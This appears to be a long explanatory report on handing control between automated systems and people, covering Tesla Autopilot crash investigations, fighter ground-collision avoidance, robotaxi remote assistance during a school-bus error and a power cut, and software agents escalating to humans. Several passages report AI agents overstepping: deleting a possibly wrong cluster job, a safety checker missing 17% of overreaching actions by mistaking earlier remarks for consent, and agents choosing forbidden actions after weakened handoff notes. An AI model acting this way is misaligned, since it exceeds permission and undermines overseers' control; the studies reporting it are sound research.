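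Where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. A forward collision warning sounded in most of the 16 crashes, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking came on in about half.

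All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, according to the cars' data. In nine of these cars, the driver monitoring gave no alert until the last minute before the crash, and in four of the nine it gave none at all. The drivers had passed the cars' readiness check but were not ready to take control. UNECE's newer rules for driver assistance require the car to warn a disengaged driver and to stop if the driver doesn't respond, but this can help only if the monitoring detects that the driver is disengaged.

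The larger analysis that closed the investigation in April 2024 found the same pattern. In 211 of the crashes it reviewed, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the 211 crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
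|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds, which is as long as some simulator experiments allow. But drivers in those experiments get a signal when the time begins, and these drivers had to notice the hazard on their own. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

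The figures don't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out every driver who looked up in time. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that US police record.

Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched off Autosteer when the driver persisted, whereas the other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that weak monitoring combined with a capable system had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do.

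### "The system was off at impact"

The fact that driver assistance was off at impact, which a carmaker may point out after a crash, explains very little about the cause. It would have been off in many of the emergency-scene crashes. At 110 km/h a car travels about 31 metres in a second, and a driver who braked at 7 m/s² with no delay would need 67 metres to stop. If Autopilot releases control one second before impact, the driver is formally in control, but nobody can prevent the crash by braking, so in practice that second is a control gap.

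Software that detects an obstacle only when it is a second away cannot give an earlier warning, so the late release may not be an attempt to shift blame.

A driver can also switch Autosteer off by accident. In 43 of the 55 crashes of this kind that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode the system.

Investigators therefore need to look at a period before the crash. In its later inquiries, NHTSA asks about any crash where the system was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. A short window leaves out drivers who took over but had not yet recovered, and Merat and colleagues found that steering could take 35 to 40 seconds to settle. Lengthening the window, however, brings in drivers who took over properly and then made an unrelated mistake.

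To judge a handover, investigators need to know what the driver could see, what the car signalled, when it released control and what anyone could still have done. Knowing that a system was on at impact doesn't prove much. For example, NHTSA set aside 165 of the 956 crashes it reviewed because another vehicle was at fault.

### The Autopilot recall and later investigations

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and changed their software remotely. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*, the update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, and added checks on roads other than controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer. Tesla agreed to the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis.

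When NHTSA closed the original investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA ran tests with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether their drivers pay more attention.

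NHTSA has since investigated Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which relies on cameras alone. In March, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles. The investigation covers nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect poor camera visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

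Blocked sensors also caused trouble on Flight 447, but there the computers detected the bad data and the autopilot disconnected at once, whereas FSD kept driving. A person who receives no signal may be worse off than one who receives a confusing signal, because they have no reason to look for a problem.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. The last interval is the notice the driver gets before having to drive alone. The letter also says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they were responsible for intervening.

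According to Electrek, this was the third federal investigation of FSD open at the time. Another concerned 58 incidents of traffic violations, such as running red lights. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, that three more fatal crashes had come to light in federal records. Parts of those records are redacted, so outsiders can learn less about the final seconds before the crashes.

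### Taking control without asking

An automatic system can also take control from a person with no notice. The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16 fighters since 2014. It is meant for pilots who are about to fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. It takes control without confirming that the pilot is ready to give it up.

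The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, then compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It acts only when waiting any longer would leave too little room to recover. For a steady dive, a simplified version of the height needed is

height = v × sin θ × t + v² × (1 − cos θ) / a,

where v is the speed, θ the dive angle, t the time needed to roll upright, and a the acceleration that bends the path upwards. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30° and 250 metres per second, takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at four times the acceleration of gravity. It needs 125 + 213, or about 340 metres, plus a safety margin.

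A warning that left the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound 250 metres above the height at which Auto GCAS acts. Fighter pilots often dive through that height deliberately and pull up themselves, so they would hear many needless warnings. Auto GCAS avoids most of these interruptions by acting later. The delay also serves as a readiness check, because a pilot who was aware of the ground would almost certainly have pulled up by then. The designers ranked avoiding collisions below doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way.

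In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the total has risen since. To count a save, someone has to judge that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground, and there is little doubt of that when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

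Few tasks other than avoiding the ground suit this method. The ground doesn't move, and engineers can map it in advance. The same manoeuvre is right nearly every time, and a needless one usually wastes a few seconds of flying. On a motorway the obstacles move, and swerving or braking hard can cause another crash. Automatic emergency braking is the closest equivalent in cars, but it often acts too late to prevent a collision, as the emergency-scene crashes show.

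Returning control is also easier in the air. When Auto GCAS finishes its manoeuvre, the aircraft is climbing away from the ground, so the pilot can take over straight away or after a few seconds of confusion. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft starts to dive again, the system can repeat the recovery. A car that has just swerved around an obstacle, however, is still in traffic and may need a competent driver within a second.

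## Remote operators who serve many vehicles

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to take over. If its software can't resolve a situation, the person who helps may be in an office a thousand miles away, connected over a mobile network and on call for many other cars. Messages over that network can get lost, as in the two generals' problem, and the person who answers knows nothing about the journey so far.

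### Advice or steering

In *remote driving*, also called teleoperation, a person steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle from a distance. In *remote assistance*, a person responds to a query from the vehicle's software or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, explained the difference to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora's specialists can advise a lorry but cannot steer or brake it.

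Remote assistance avoids most of the transfer problem because the software never releases control. There can be no control gap while the software is working, and no overlap if the remote agent has no controls. A lost message causes a delay, but it can't leave a moving vehicle without a driver.

An agent's readiness is also easier to check than a driver's. At Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, agents who log out for a break immediately stop receiving requests. May Mobility asks its agents before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses them too.

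Remote driving brings the transfer problem back, so companies that allow it keep the speed very low. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a stranded car. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits the speed to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car that detected a lost connection after half a second and braked at 4 m/s² would stop within five metres. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

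### One request for help

Motional, another robotaxi company, described its procedure to Markey in some detail. Together with Waymo's letter, it shows what happens during a request:

1. The car detects something it is unsure about, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point.
2. It comes to a safe stop. A Waymo car may instead keep driving while it asks.
3. It sends the agent information about the scene and, at Motional, a proposed plan.
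4. It waits for an answer. Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent replies.
5. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area.
6. The car checks the advice against what its own sensors detect at that moment.
7. It follows the advice, delays or refuses. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

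If the connection fails, Motional's cars carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

### Delays on the link and at the desk

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares how long a message takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent. A dash means the office published no figure.

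| Company | Typical delay | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and others as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time, so a remote driver would be steering by an outdated image of its position. The office knows of no research that sets an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

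In remote assistance, the link probably accounts for the smaller part of the delay. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", which includes the time the agent needs to look at the scene and respond. The link to the Philippines adds a tenth of a second, which hardly matters by comparison, although Markey's office treats it as a serious risk.

How quickly an agent understands an unfamiliar scene matters more, and the companies' published delays don't measure it. Experiments with drivers offer only a rough guide. Slow drivers in the Braunschweig simulator needed 12 to 15 seconds to understand the situation, even though they were already sitting in the car. A remote agent may need as long or longer to plan a path through roadworks, but should need much less time to say whether a traffic light is working.

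A narrow question therefore gets a faster answer, but it also gives the agent less reason to look at the rest of the scene. Even when they do look, Motional's agents rely on the car's exterior cameras and sensors, so they can't see anything hidden from the car.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

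Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That is believable when an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, because the car can detect the cyclist. But the software is least able to reject bad advice on the questions where the car most needs a person's help. The Waymo car had requested help with the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

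Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was not in the Philippines, so the longer delay on connections there was not the cause, but the NTSB has not yet determined what was. One possible safeguard is to require a second agent to agree before a car passes something that might be a school bus. This would help less if both agents saw the same poor picture.

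Remote assistance also can't help if the car never requests it. In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, in some cases because the software had failed to recognise the zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does not mention remote staff playing any part in these events. The recall remedy makes more remote assistance available when a car enters such a zone.

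### How many operators a fleet needs

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help. But Waymo did report that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and that they supported 400,000 trips a week. Even if they worked without a pause, the agents could spend an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each trip.

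One person can serve many vehicles because each needs help only occasionally. Suppose each of 100 vehicles requests help once an hour, and each request takes an average of one minute to answer. That makes 100 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 1.7 operators. Two could just keep up, but requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together, so some vehicles would have to wait. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which also assumes that some requests take longer than others.

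| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 2 min 16 s |
| 3 | 30% | 13 s |
| 4 | 10% | 3 s |

Three operators are enough if a car can safely wait briefly for help, but four would suit a company whose cars stop in the road whenever they request it.

The formula assumes that cars request help independently of one another. That assumption can fail when a flood, a large parade or a faulty map affects every car at once. If a shared cause makes each car send requests five times as often, the cars generate 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 8.3 operators. Three operators can answer only 180 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 320 requests every hour for as long as that rate continues.

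The size of the fleet limits the queue, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. After about ten minutes, a third of the fleet would be waiting. The queue would eventually settle at 61 cars, with three more being helped and 36 driving, and each car would wait about 20 minutes for an operator. Most of the fleet would be stopped in the street, even though the company had avoided every control gap.

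Nine operators could handle the surge, but on an ordinary day more than seven would be idle. They would also get little practice, a problem Bainbridge described in earlier control rooms.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes sent a request to remote assistance to confirm that it was safe before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these confirmations as a precaution that the company introduced in its early days and had not yet adapted to the size of its fleet.

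The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) later told California's utilities regulator that they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. The table combines the company's account with the city's, from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
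| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning building. A Waymo blocks one of their vehicles |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

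People had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*) that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two cars. But the city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how many agents were on duty, so outsiders can't tell how large the surge was. By a rough calculation, it need not have been enormous to overwhelm them. Suppose 3,000 cars were on the road, each normally needed one minute of help an hour, and 70 agents shared the work. On an ordinary day, 50 agents would be busy. If the 829 cars in the affected area began asking for help two and a half times as often, the work would exceed what all 70 could handle. Cars in other cities would then have to wait too, unless the company reserved agents for them.

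A queue like this can also make itself longer, because stationary cars cause congestion that creates problems for the cars behind them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

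### Waiting on the hotline

Emergency workers who wanted a car moved also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it apparently on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests.

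These calls mattered because the fire department's procedure for moving a car depends on the company. Firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release control to a firefighter, who drives it away. Control then passes from the car to a person beside it, but only with the approval of a remote worker who may be too busy to answer.

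The dispatchers had faced the problem before. On 8 June 2025 they called the hotline five times over four hours, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That distinction is useful, but the software did contribute in one respect. A car that requested confirmation waited until it got an answer, as a database computer does when its coordinator doesn't reply. The car already had a workable default, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop, a rule most local drivers know. After a timeout, it could have proceeded cautiously under that rule if it detected that the junction was clear, or otherwise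 looked for somewhere to pull over.

Aurora's safety rules require a lorry to stay safe even if no specialist ever responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. But a rule that protects one vehicle doesn't necessarily keep traffic moving, because a city street may have nowhere for hundreds of cars to pull over.

### What changed after the power cut

To handle such surges, Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, so they can react sooner. The company can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations.

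Marking the area is probably the more effective change. One decision about a district replaces hundreds of answers about single junctions and keeps requests with that shared cause out of the queue. But a mistake about the district affects every car there at once.

Neither measure would help much with a surge that nobody had foreseen. Zoox has a more general safeguard. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis works whatever the cause of the surge, if the company acts before the cars are stuck. Waymo suspended its service about an hour after requests surged, and by then many cars were blocking streets.

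Extra staff would also be useless if they couldn't connect to the cars. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the December power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. An earthquake could do the same across the whole city and block the places where cars would normally pull over.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of a company's fleet, joint exercises, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate remote operations. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking to address.

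The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions before approving an expansion of the service in August. But the city's main complaint concerned people outside the cars, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. To plan for them, the city needs to know where cars stopped and for how long, but Waymo treats those details as confidential.

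## Software agents that pass tasks to people

A software agent that waits for an answer usually holds up only its own task, whereas a waiting robotaxi can block a street. The agent can therefore ask more questions and give people longer to reply. But the person replying knows only what the agent passes on, and may be reading it in the middle of other work.

### What makes an agent stop

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. Any of five things could lead it to pass a case to an employee:

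- *Low confidence.* A customer asks for "the usual discount", and the agent can't find one on the account.
- *Conflicting evidence.* The courier recorded a delivery, but the customer has sent a photo of an empty doorstep.
- *Lack of authority.* The refund is larger than the agent may approve.
- *Repeated failure.* The payment system has rejected the refund three times.
- *An action that cannot be undone.* The customer wants the shop to delete an account and its purchase history.

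An agent's confidence in a decision is separate from its authority to act on it. Even with complete confidence that a customer deserves a refund, it may have no authority to pay it. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a capable model may have no permission to act and a weak one may have broad credentials.

Confidence is also hard to measure. In an example policy from the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a person fully reviews outputs with confidence below 0.70 and spot-checks those between 0.70 and 0.85. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, and 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. A company that changes models may therefore have to set its thresholds again.

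An agent can also be confidently wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Because an agent that sees no ambiguity has no reason to ask, a rule about irreversible actions should depend on the action, however confident the agent is.

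Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate program checks risky actions before they run. If the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, the agent stops and turns to the user. Three blocks in a row suggest the agent is stuck on one obstacle, and twenty in total suggest it keeps overstepping in different ways.

### How often agents ask

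Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in real use in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
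| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent could presumably have asked first. A Claude model sorted the reasons, and privacy rules kept researchers from reading the conversations to check its work. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

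New users interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Experienced users interrupted about 9%, even though they were twice as likely to let the agent run without approving each step. They seem to have switched from checking everything to watching for trouble.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only about 0.8%, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. An agent that asked for confirmation only before such actions would interrupt someone about once every 125 actions.

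### What the person should receive

A customer with two open orders writes to cancel one without saying which. If the agent passes the question to an employee, its message needs five things.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The original goal | The customer wrote "Please cancel my order" |
| Work done | The agent found two open orders, one for a lamp and one for a desk |
| Current state | Neither order has shipped, and the agent has changed nothing |
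| Reason for stopping | The message could refer to either order |
| What is needed to resume | A choice between the lamp and the desk |

An employee who knows the customer can answer in seconds with all of this information, but without the current state, they would have to check whether the agent had already cancelled something.

In CHAP's example of the problem, a customer support manager takes over a shift at three in the morning and spends twenty minutes piecing the situation together from a chat of 200 messages. Under the protocol, one note covers three cases: the first needs no action, the second is with the legal team, and the third has a draft reply that quotes an outdated shipping policy and must not be sent as it stands. The scenario is invented, but a summary can easily leave out warnings like the one about the draft reply.

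### Warnings that weaken in handoff notes

A handoff note can include a warning but word it so weakly that the next agent disregards it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor summary that needs security approval before anyone sends it. A reviewer notices that the approval is missing, but the handoff note describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the gap and tries to send the summary anyway.

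The researchers ran 1,296 trials of this kind with six model configurations. In each trial, one model call correctly identified the obstacle, another wrote the note, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. The table shows four of the ways they produced the notes.

| How the note presented the restriction | Restriction weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 0% | 0% |
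| Left the approval for the recipient to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised with a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two agents. Restoring four facts cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero: that the task must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what the agent could safely do in the meantime. When the researchers left out only the instruction to stop, 7.0% of actions were forbidden, but leaving out any one of the other facts led to no forbidden actions. A note should therefore state explicitly what the recipient must not do, even if that seems obvious from the missing approval.

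These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the experiment's basic instructions told the receiving agent that a caveat alone should not stop it from acting. The recipients were also models, whereas an employee might know the policy or phone the security team. An employee who knows only what is in the note could still be misled in the same way.

### How much of the record to pass on

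Passing on the complete record would preserve every restriction, but a long record can mislead its reader. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Handoff Tax*, though with transfers between models, not to people. A cheaper model started on real programming problems, and a stronger one from the same family took over partway through. The study's 58,000 runs also included transfers in the opposite direction.

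In the Claude pair, the cheaper model alone solved 60.7% of the problems and the stronger model alone solved 79.2%. When the stronger model took over with the full record, it solved 69.2%, which achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The next table shows the share of that improvement achieved with each kind of record. The stronger model always received the files as the cheaper one had left them.

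| What came with the files | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 47% | 36% |
| A summary by the cheaper model | 60% | 40% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% |

For the Claude pair, discarding the cheaper model's work and starting again with the stronger model would have been better. This cost $0.90 per problem, including the wasted work, compared with $1.61 for continuing from the full record. But a cheaper model taking over from a stronger one did better with the full record than with the files alone, presumably because the record contained better ideas than its own.

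A person who takes over from an agent might also keep following its mistaken ideas, but these results can't show that. The transfers came at preset points, whether or not the cheaper model was having trouble, and few people would read a whole record. Together with the results on weakened warnings, these results suggest that a note should include restrictions word for word and list what the agent has changed. The agent's reasoning can go in a linked record.

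### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

Brightbeam AI published a draft of CHAP in June 2026. CHAP defines a common set of messages for people and agents to use in shared work. Every message normally goes through a Coordinator, a program that checks whether the sender may send it, updates the task and adds the message to a permanent log.

A handoff takes four steps:

1. A person or agent proposes the handoff, naming the tasks and describing their status, the next action, any obstacles and the rules that apply.
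2. The Coordinator checks the proposal and logs it.
3. The recipient accepts.
4. The Coordinator reassigns the tasks to the recipient.

If a proposal is lost, the task stays with the proposer. If the recipient isn't sure that their acceptance arrived, they can safely send it again, because the Coordinator rejects any message it has already processed. The Coordinator's record determines who has the task, much as a coordinator determines the outcome of a two-phase commit. The weak point is also similar. If a network fault separates two Coordinators that serve the same workspace, they can accept different messages. The conflict shows in their logs once the connection returns, but under CHAP, people have to resolve it.

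Acceptance doesn't prove that anyone has started work, either. In the shift-change example, the recipient is a team, which can accept a task without any member taking it on.

An agent that shouldn't decide a case can declare an *abstention*. It gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority, and the Coordinator opens an escalation to a suitable person or group. Colleagues don't have to guess whether a silent agent has refused, has crashed or is still working. A manager can also count the abstentions in each category. Frequent abstentions for insufficient evidence may mean the agent lacks access to a database it needs.

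For smaller doubts, the agent can ask a question while it works. It lists the possible answers, sets a deadline and names a default that applies if nobody replies. In one CHAP example, a staff helpdesk agent asks whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. The options are yes, no and case by case. The default is case by case, which doesn't commit the employer to anything.

The software has a TypeScript version and a Python version, and each handles all 39 types of request in the draft. Both pass the same set of tests, which shows that they process the tested messages in the same way. As of June, tests with invalid messages were incomplete, an independent team had not yet produced its version, and field trials had not taken place. The intended benefits for people at work, such as faster shift changes and better decisions, have therefore not yet been demonstrated.

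### When nobody answers

An agent that gets no reply can wait, act on a default or abandon the task safely. Existing software does all three. When Claude Code reaches its limit on blocked actions, it waits for the user, or exits if it is running where it can't prompt anyone. If a CHAP question goes unanswered, the agent acts on the default.

The case of the lamp and the desk, with invented figures, shows how to choose. Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that the customer means the lamp. Cancelling the wrong order costs $50 in postage, refunds and goodwill, and each hour of delay costs $3. The agent can safely abandon the task by putting both orders on hold and asking the customer to choose, which costs $8 in staff time and annoyance. Employees answer the agent's question correctly after one hour in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, nobody answers until the next morning, 14 hours later.

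| Policy | Answer after 1 hour (90%) | No answer until morning (10%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait as long as it takes | $3 | $42 | $6.90 |
| After 2 hours, cancel the lamp | $3 | $16 | $4.30 |
| After 2 hours, hold both orders | $3 | $14 | $4.10 |

Asking is worthwhile here because cancelling the lamp immediately would cost $10 on average (20% of $50) and holding both orders immediately would cost $8. But much of the benefit is lost if the agent waits with no time limit, because nobody sees a few of the questions.

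Once the two hours are up, the choice between guessing and abandoning depends on how sure the agent is. If p is the chance that the guess is right, guessing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action < cost of abandoning safely.

With these costs, p has to be above 84%. At 80% the agent should hold both orders, and at 90% it should cancel the lamp.

The cost of a mistake matters even more. If the shop could restore a cancelled order for $5, guessing would cost $1 on average, which is less than the cost of an hour's delay, so the agent shouldn't ask. If the desk were made to order and the workshop would charge $1,000 to start again, even an agent that was 99% sure should hold both orders.

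Waiting can also amount to acting. If the lamp leaves the warehouse at five o'clock, an agent that waits until morning has in effect decided to send it. The deadline for an answer therefore has to leave enough time to carry out the fallback before the outcome is fixed.

An agent can safely abandon a task only if it first finishes or reverses the current step, or records exactly what is incomplete. Ending the program prevents further mistakes but doesn't undo earlier steps, so an agent that stops halfway may have paid a refund without cancelling the order.

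### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the agent waits overnight for an employee's answer. At eight in the morning, the customer writes again to say that they meant the desk. At nine, the employee tells the agent to cancel the lamp. The reply answers the question the agent asked, but the situation has changed since then, which makes it a *stale approval*.

Before acting on a person's answer, the agent should recheck the conditions the answer depends on. It records these when it asks its question, for instance that neither order has shipped and that the customer has sent nothing new. If any of them has changed when the reply comes, it asks again with the new facts.

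A check can go out of date. If the agent confirms that the lamp is still in the warehouse and the courier collects it a second later, the cancellation comes too late. The order system can prevent this with a single instruction that cancels the lamp only if it has not shipped. This works only for facts that the system controls. For anything else, such as whether a customer has changed their mind without saying so, the shop can only keep the time between the check and the action short, for example by letting approvals expire after a few hours.

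Some tools already have part of this protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the checker receives the current state of a user's files before it allows or blocks a command that could discard unsaved changes. In CHAP, a signed approval can contain a fingerprint calculated from the approved document, so any later edit makes the approval invalid. The fingerprint can't detect changes outside the document, such as a client going bankrupt after a contract is approved.

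The experiment by Sun and colleagues indirectly supports rechecking. When they told agents to check for authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the notes were as misleading as before. But the permissions never changed during a trial, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would notice an approval that was out of date.

An agent can also treat a valid approval as covering something else. Anthropic tested an early version of its checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the checker let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark or approval as consent. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An approval should therefore name the exact action and its target.

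### How much human involvement helps

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents gain from working with a person. It tests five models on 397 tasks in six areas, including airline bookings, programming and research, with another model playing the human. In one task, a customer wants the cheapest flights on the following day. An agent working alone kept the original business-class cabin, while one that could ask the customer learned that they wanted economy.

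When the agent and human worked as equal partners, exchanging questions and suggestions, the success rate was 8.4 percentage points higher on average than when the agent worked alone. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't use the help. Claude Sonnet 4 solved no research tasks with or without a partner. It usually consulted its partner very little before submitting a finished proposal, so having a human available is of little use to an agent that doesn't recognise when to ask.

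The researchers also tested a third level with GPT-4.1, in which the simulated human volunteered information at a fixed point.

| Level of participation | Programming tasks solved | Research tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Equal partnership | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Human volunteers information | 63.5% | 70.0% |

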